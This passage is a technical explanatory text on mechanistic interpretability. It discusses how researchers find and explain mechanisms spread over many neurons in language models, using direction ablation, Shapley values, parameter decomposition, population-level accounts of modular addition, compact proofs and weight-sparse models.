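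| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 27–29 points |

The ranges cover the two methods of measuring importance. Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Ablating the circuit for addition, for example, might show only that addition needs parts that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. A large component can contribute to many tasks in different ways, so two tasks can share it without sharing a mechanism.

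Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons were important for most prompts. This could mean that each prompt has its own mechanism, but it could also result from noisy contributions to a single sum. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally on average, with independent errors on each prompt. Each neuron would then rank in the top ten on about 10% of prompts, and almost none would do so on half of them. The task's circuit would therefore be empty, even though all 100 neurons took part in the same computation on every prompt.

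## How can a mechanism spread over many components be found and explained?

When a model's answer depends on the combined effect of many neurons, researchers can look for something those neurons share, such as a direction in the residual stream that they all write to. A search for the most important neurons considers each one separately, so it can miss their combined effect.

### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

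Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.05 to the stream along the same direction, which makes 5 in total. Removing one neuron still leaves 4.95. Direction ablation removes the whole 5 at once. Let h be the layer's output and u a vector of length 1 that points in the shared direction. The ablation replaces h with

h − (h·u)u.

The product h·u, which is 5 here, is how far h extends along u. Subtracting (h·u)u reduces this to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged, so the researcher doesn't need to know which neurons carried the feature.

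*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares removing a single unit's output with removing a direction from a layer's whole output, in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP layer's budget went to units that combine two values between 0 and 1 as A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"). One unit in the first layer separated function tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words. Removing this unit's output raised the loss by less than 0.001 nats. (The loss is the negative natural log of the probability given to the right token, so a rise of 0.001 nats lowers that probability by about 0.1%.) Removing the direction that encodes the same distinction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

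Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so researchers who remove single units will underestimate its effect. That is plausible, but the ratios are weaker evidence than they look because they are given without the underlying losses. If removing a random direction raised the loss by 0.00001 nats, removing the shared direction would raise it by about 0.0015 nats, barely above the upper limit for a single unit. A random direction is also a weak control because it usually captures very little of the variation in the layer's 768-dimensional output. A fairer control would be an unrelated direction along which the output varies as much as it does along the shared one.

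Another result supports redundancy more directly. Removing the special units from all 12 layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5. All of these results come from one training run of a small model with an unusual design.

Direction ablation also requires a candidate direction u, and it affects any other feature whose direction overlaps with u. If a second feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with u, the ablation lowers that feature's reading by 9%.

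### Dividing the credit

Some components have no direction in common but still work together. Shapley values divide the credit for an outcome among them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 for players who earn a joint payoff. Start with every component ablated, restore them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the outcome changes when component i returns. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

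φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum covers every subset S of the other components, where |S| is the number of components in S, n is the total number of components, and v(S) is the outcome when only the components in S are present.

Suppose three voters all vote yes, and a proposal passes if it gets at least two yes votes. Removing any one voter leaves two, so single ablation gives each voter an effect of zero. The Shapley value also counts cases in which others are missing. For voter A, these are:

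| Others present | Outcome without A | Outcome with A | A's effect | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Only C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The average effect is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. By symmetry, B and C also get 1/3, so the three values add up to the whole outcome. Shapley values always add up this way, however the components interact.

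Computing exact Shapley values usually takes too much computation, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can sample random orders instead, but estimating small values accurately takes many samples. If each head is decisive in one order out of 144, sampling a thousand orders takes about 145,000 ablations and still leaves a typical error of more than a third of the true value.

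A more basic objection is that Shapley values hide how the components interact. With three interchangeable components, every rule gives the same values:

| Rule | Effect of removing one from all three | Effect of restoring one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sum of thirds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two ablation columns distinguish all four rules, while the Shapley column distinguishes none. A Shapley value also averages over many badly damaged networks. In a large network, about half of a component's value comes from cases where more than half of the other components are missing, and later layers may then behave in ways that never occur in normal use. Shapley values therefore show that redundant components matter, but not what they do.

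### Splitting up the weights

Neurons and heads may be the wrong units for explaining a mechanism spread over many of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) instead splits a model's weight matrices into subcomponents that add up to approximately the original weights. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in the layer's output, and it can involve many neurons or heads at once.

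The method trains the subcomponents together with a second network that estimates how important each one is for each token. As few subcomponents as possible should be important at a time. Any subset that contains all the important ones should reproduce the model's output, whether it includes none, some or all of the unimportant ones.

To see the difference, suppose a model's output is 2. Component A adds 5, B subtracts 5, and C adds 2.

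| Components present | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| A and C | 7 |
| B and C | −3 |

Under the weaker rule, C alone explains the output, because ablating A and B together changes nothing. This explanation fails under the stricter rule, because two of the subsets that contain C, {A, C} and {B, C}, give the wrong output. A and B therefore count as important, and an explanation has to include the fact that they cancel each other out.

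Explanations that have nothing to do with the model would also pass under the weaker rule. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a researcher who invents, for each text, a new set of weights that alone reproduces the model's output on it. The result is a lookup table, yet it passes under the weaker rule, which only tests each set with everything else absent. It fails under the stricter rule because weights invented for other texts would disrupt the output. The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains one text and a second set explains another, both sets together must still work on both texts.

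No one can test every subset, so the method tries random ablations and searches for the most damaging ones. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 of them were important for any one token.

| What remains | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
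| Important ones, with the rest ablated to random degrees | 2.84 |
| Only those with any importance | 2.94 |

The last row means that the typical probability of the right token is about a fifth lower than in the original model. The original model reached the same level after 12% of its training.

Ablations found by a deliberate search for damaging ones did far more harm. The divergence between the two models' token probabilities, where 0 means no difference, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. The decomposition therefore doesn't satisfy the strict rule.

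Perhaps no good decomposition should satisfy the strict rule completely. Suppose 10,000 unused components each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random. Their total is typically about 1 or −1, but ablating only the negative ones leaves a total of about 50. The rule would then count thousands of components as important only because ablating some of them stops their noise from cancelling. To prevent this, the search has to use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, so it can't easily exploit errors that are specific to one text. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, so it is unclear how much of the damage from these ablations comes from missing mechanisms and how much from harmless noise.

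The strict rule handles cancellation better than it handles spare copies. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, every subset containing the first works, and so does every subset containing the second. Either can then count as the important one under the rule, so the choice between them is still arbitrary.

In the network that adds modulo 23, this kind of decomposition could reduce the number of units but would not explain the cancellation. A neuron's input weight for the number n is

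α cos(ωn + φ) = α cos φ cos(ωn) − α sin φ sin(ωn).

The input weights of all neurons with one frequency are therefore mixtures of two patterns, cos(ωn) and sin(ωn), so two subcomponents can replace about 46 neurons. But the method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. This network uses all 11 frequencies on every question, so preferring few important subcomponents would not single them out. The errors also cancel after the ReLU, when the neurons' outputs are summed, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they haven't yet explained how subcomponents interact at nonlinear steps like the ReLU.

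### Describing the population

Listing every weight of the modulo-23 network's 512 neurons takes 23,552 numbers. Describing each neuron by its frequency, its phase and the heights of its two waves reduces this to 2,048. Both lists describe the neurons one by one, so they don't explain why the errors cancel. The errors cancel because all 11 frequencies occur across the population, the phases within each frequency are spread around the cycle, and each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase.

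*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates a network's structure with what makes it compressible. By that standard, the statement about the whole population of neurons captures most of the structure here, while the exact phase of neuron 217 captures almost none.

The population statement also leads to predictions that a list of important neurons would not suggest. For example, the effect of removing equally strong neurons depends on their phases as well as their number. Suppose a frequency has 48 neurons of equal strength with evenly spaced phases. Removing every second neuron halves the signal but leaves the errors balanced. Removing a different set of 24 can leave only phases in two opposite quarters of the cycle. When doubled, these phases cover only half a cycle, so 64% of the 2φ error remains, and this error can be about 1.3 times as large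 as the signal.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a population-level explanation of this kind in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied a small transformer that adds modulo 59 with 512 neurons and four main frequencies. If a frequency had infinitely many neurons with every possible phase, their sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

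where φ runs over a full cycle, a and b are the inputs, and c is a possible answer. The result is the signal wave, with its peak at c = a + b. A real network approximates the integral with a limited number of neurons, much as a student estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle measures the height of the curve, and its weights determine the rectangle's width. No particular rectangle is essential, provided the others cover the curve well enough.

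The phases don't have to be spaced perfectly evenly. At one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Independent random phases would also give a standard deviation close to the mean, so the phases in this network are closer to random than to evenly spaced. Not every network showed the full pattern. Of 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and 78 of those clearly doubled the phase at every main frequency.

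The errors in a short explanation can lead to a better one. The integral account predicts that the signal shrinks when a and b are nearly half a cycle apart. A formula with this shrinking explained 86% of the variation in the logits, but one without it explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, much weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. These second waves strengthen the correct answer where the main waves are weak.

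### What an intervention says about a component's role

Predictions like these can test what a component does, not just whether it matters. Hu and colleagues, who compared ablated models with songbirds, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If ablating a component changes the answer, the component is causally relevant in that experiment. But many operations could produce the same change, so the result doesn't establish what the component does. They recommend first stating the supposed operation, then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects and what it should leave unchanged.

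A neuron in the addition network is thought to add a wave of a particular frequency and phase, so removing it should change the logits in a wave across the 23 answers. Among questions with the same difference between the two numbers, the size of this wave should rise and fall as their sum increases. Few other roles would explain this pattern, so it would be stronger evidence than a small drop in the margin, which many roles would explain.

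Working out how several components depend on one another takes more than one intervention. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that were waiting to make a movement. Neural activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, the two might do so redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that the halves are partly redundant and that one can restore the other. Conditional co-ablation applies the same logic to language models by testing a component again after its partners have been removed.

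Hu and colleagues also argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. A method that searches for important attention heads will tend to return heads, even if the computation is organised at another level. Researchers can test the choice by checking what stays the same when they retrain the network or rerun the method. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different features that still span reproducible subspaces. In that case, the subspace is a better candidate for the explanation than any one feature.

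### Proofs as a test of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), proposes a demanding way to compare plausible explanations of the same network. Researchers use each explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering that number much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, however it was produced.

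Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1, so if the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention that the two share.

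The longest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that the head averages the contributions of the numbers it reads. If the network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them, so the proof doesn't need to check the mixtures. The shortest proofs also use details of how attention depends on the numbers.

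| Type of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the attention pattern and the fact that some quantities barely vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignores that these quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that understanding helps, because one extra fact about the network doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. For one group of short proofs, the guarantee was also tighter in networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The shortest proofs still guarantee far less than the true accuracy of 99.9%.

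The main obstacle is noise with no known structure. Attention in these networks depends on a product of four matrices. One simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes this product very well. But approximating three of the matrices separately and assuming that the small errors combined in the worst possible way gave a calculated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

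The same problem arises when many noisy components contribute to a sum. The 100 components have a total signal of 100, which easily exceeds their typical total error of 30. But if each error is either 3 or −3, the total error could reach 300. A proof that uses only the size of each error can't rule this out, so it can't guarantee that any answer is correct. Adding components doesn't help, because the worst-case error grows as fast as the signal.

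A proof can do better if it uses the reason the errors cancel. If the phases are evenly spaced, one line of algebra shows that the errors sum to zero for every input. There is no such shortcut when the errors merely happen to have mixed signs. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation, at least for humans, of why errors don't build up across layers.

Understanding only part of a mechanism's structure gives only a partial guarantee about its behaviour. When Yip and colleagues compared their transformer's sums with the ideal integral, the actual errors were 3% to 5%, but their short proofs could guarantee only that the errors were below 48% to 70%. The proofs add up the largest error that each rectangle could make. But the rectangles overestimate the area under some regions of the curve and underestimate it under neighbouring ones, so the errors partly cancel.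 The researchers found no computationally efficient way to calculate that cancellation.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

A statistical estimate can account for typical cancellation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. Their method starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. More detailed versions also track how groups of neurons vary together.

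In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much computation to be as accurate as the method. With four hidden layers, it would need 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating rare events, including some that would probably never appear in a sample that took a similar amount of computation.

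These networks had random weights, whereas training creates dependencies between neurons, and even weak shared errors can dominate a sum. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of structure and randomness, but leave this to future work. If the approach succeeds, an explanation of a noisy and redundant mechanism could describe the structure exactly and summarise the remaining noise by its statistics. It would still be an estimate, and the network could fail on rare inputs where the errors add up instead of cancelling.

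The method comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, the group defines explaining a network as making such an estimate of its performance based on how the network works. The researchers studied three networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They fully understand the smallest, but not the largest, which has only 432 parameters.

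### Better units, other explanations or different models

One response to these difficulties is that distributed mechanisms limit what circuits can explain. If any five of ten components are enough, naming a particular five is arbitrary, and saying that any five will do is shorter and more accurate. A stronger version of this view follows from the speculation of Gross and colleagues that there may be no short reason why a network's errors stay small. If so, even a description of the whole population will leave part of the network's reliability unexplained.

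This argument is a stronger objection to lists of individual neurons than to circuits in general. A diagram can show that one group of heads finds a repeated name and another group copies the other name, without implying that every head is necessary. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as an open question whether researchers should expect a single correct description of a mechanism.

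Other researchers think we need better units of analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues found that many of their subcomponents in attention layers had a recognisable function but were spread across several heads. A mechanism can therefore look distributed only because researchers divided the model into heads. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small model and a decomposition that is still fragile. It also doesn't cover cases like the addition network, where the cancellation depends on many neurons whichever units we choose.

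A third approach is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For some simple tasks, they could isolate small circuits whose parts had understandable functions. Sparser models were less capable at a given size, and the team had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable as the models grew.

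Training a model to have few connections may remove the spread-out mechanism instead of explaining it. Averaging over many noisy contributions requires many connections, so a model with few has to rely on cleaner signals or make more errors. The sparse model's circuits show one way to do a task, but an ordinary model might do it differently. Gao and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to link sparse models to existing dense ones, and such a link would be necessary for explaining models already in use.

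Oskin's model takes a related approach by including units designed to have a readable logical form. With a quarter of each MLP layer's budget in these units, it predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model but did worse on a grammar test. When the share was above half, training always broke down. Removing one of the readable units made almost no difference, so training still spread features across many units despite their readable form.
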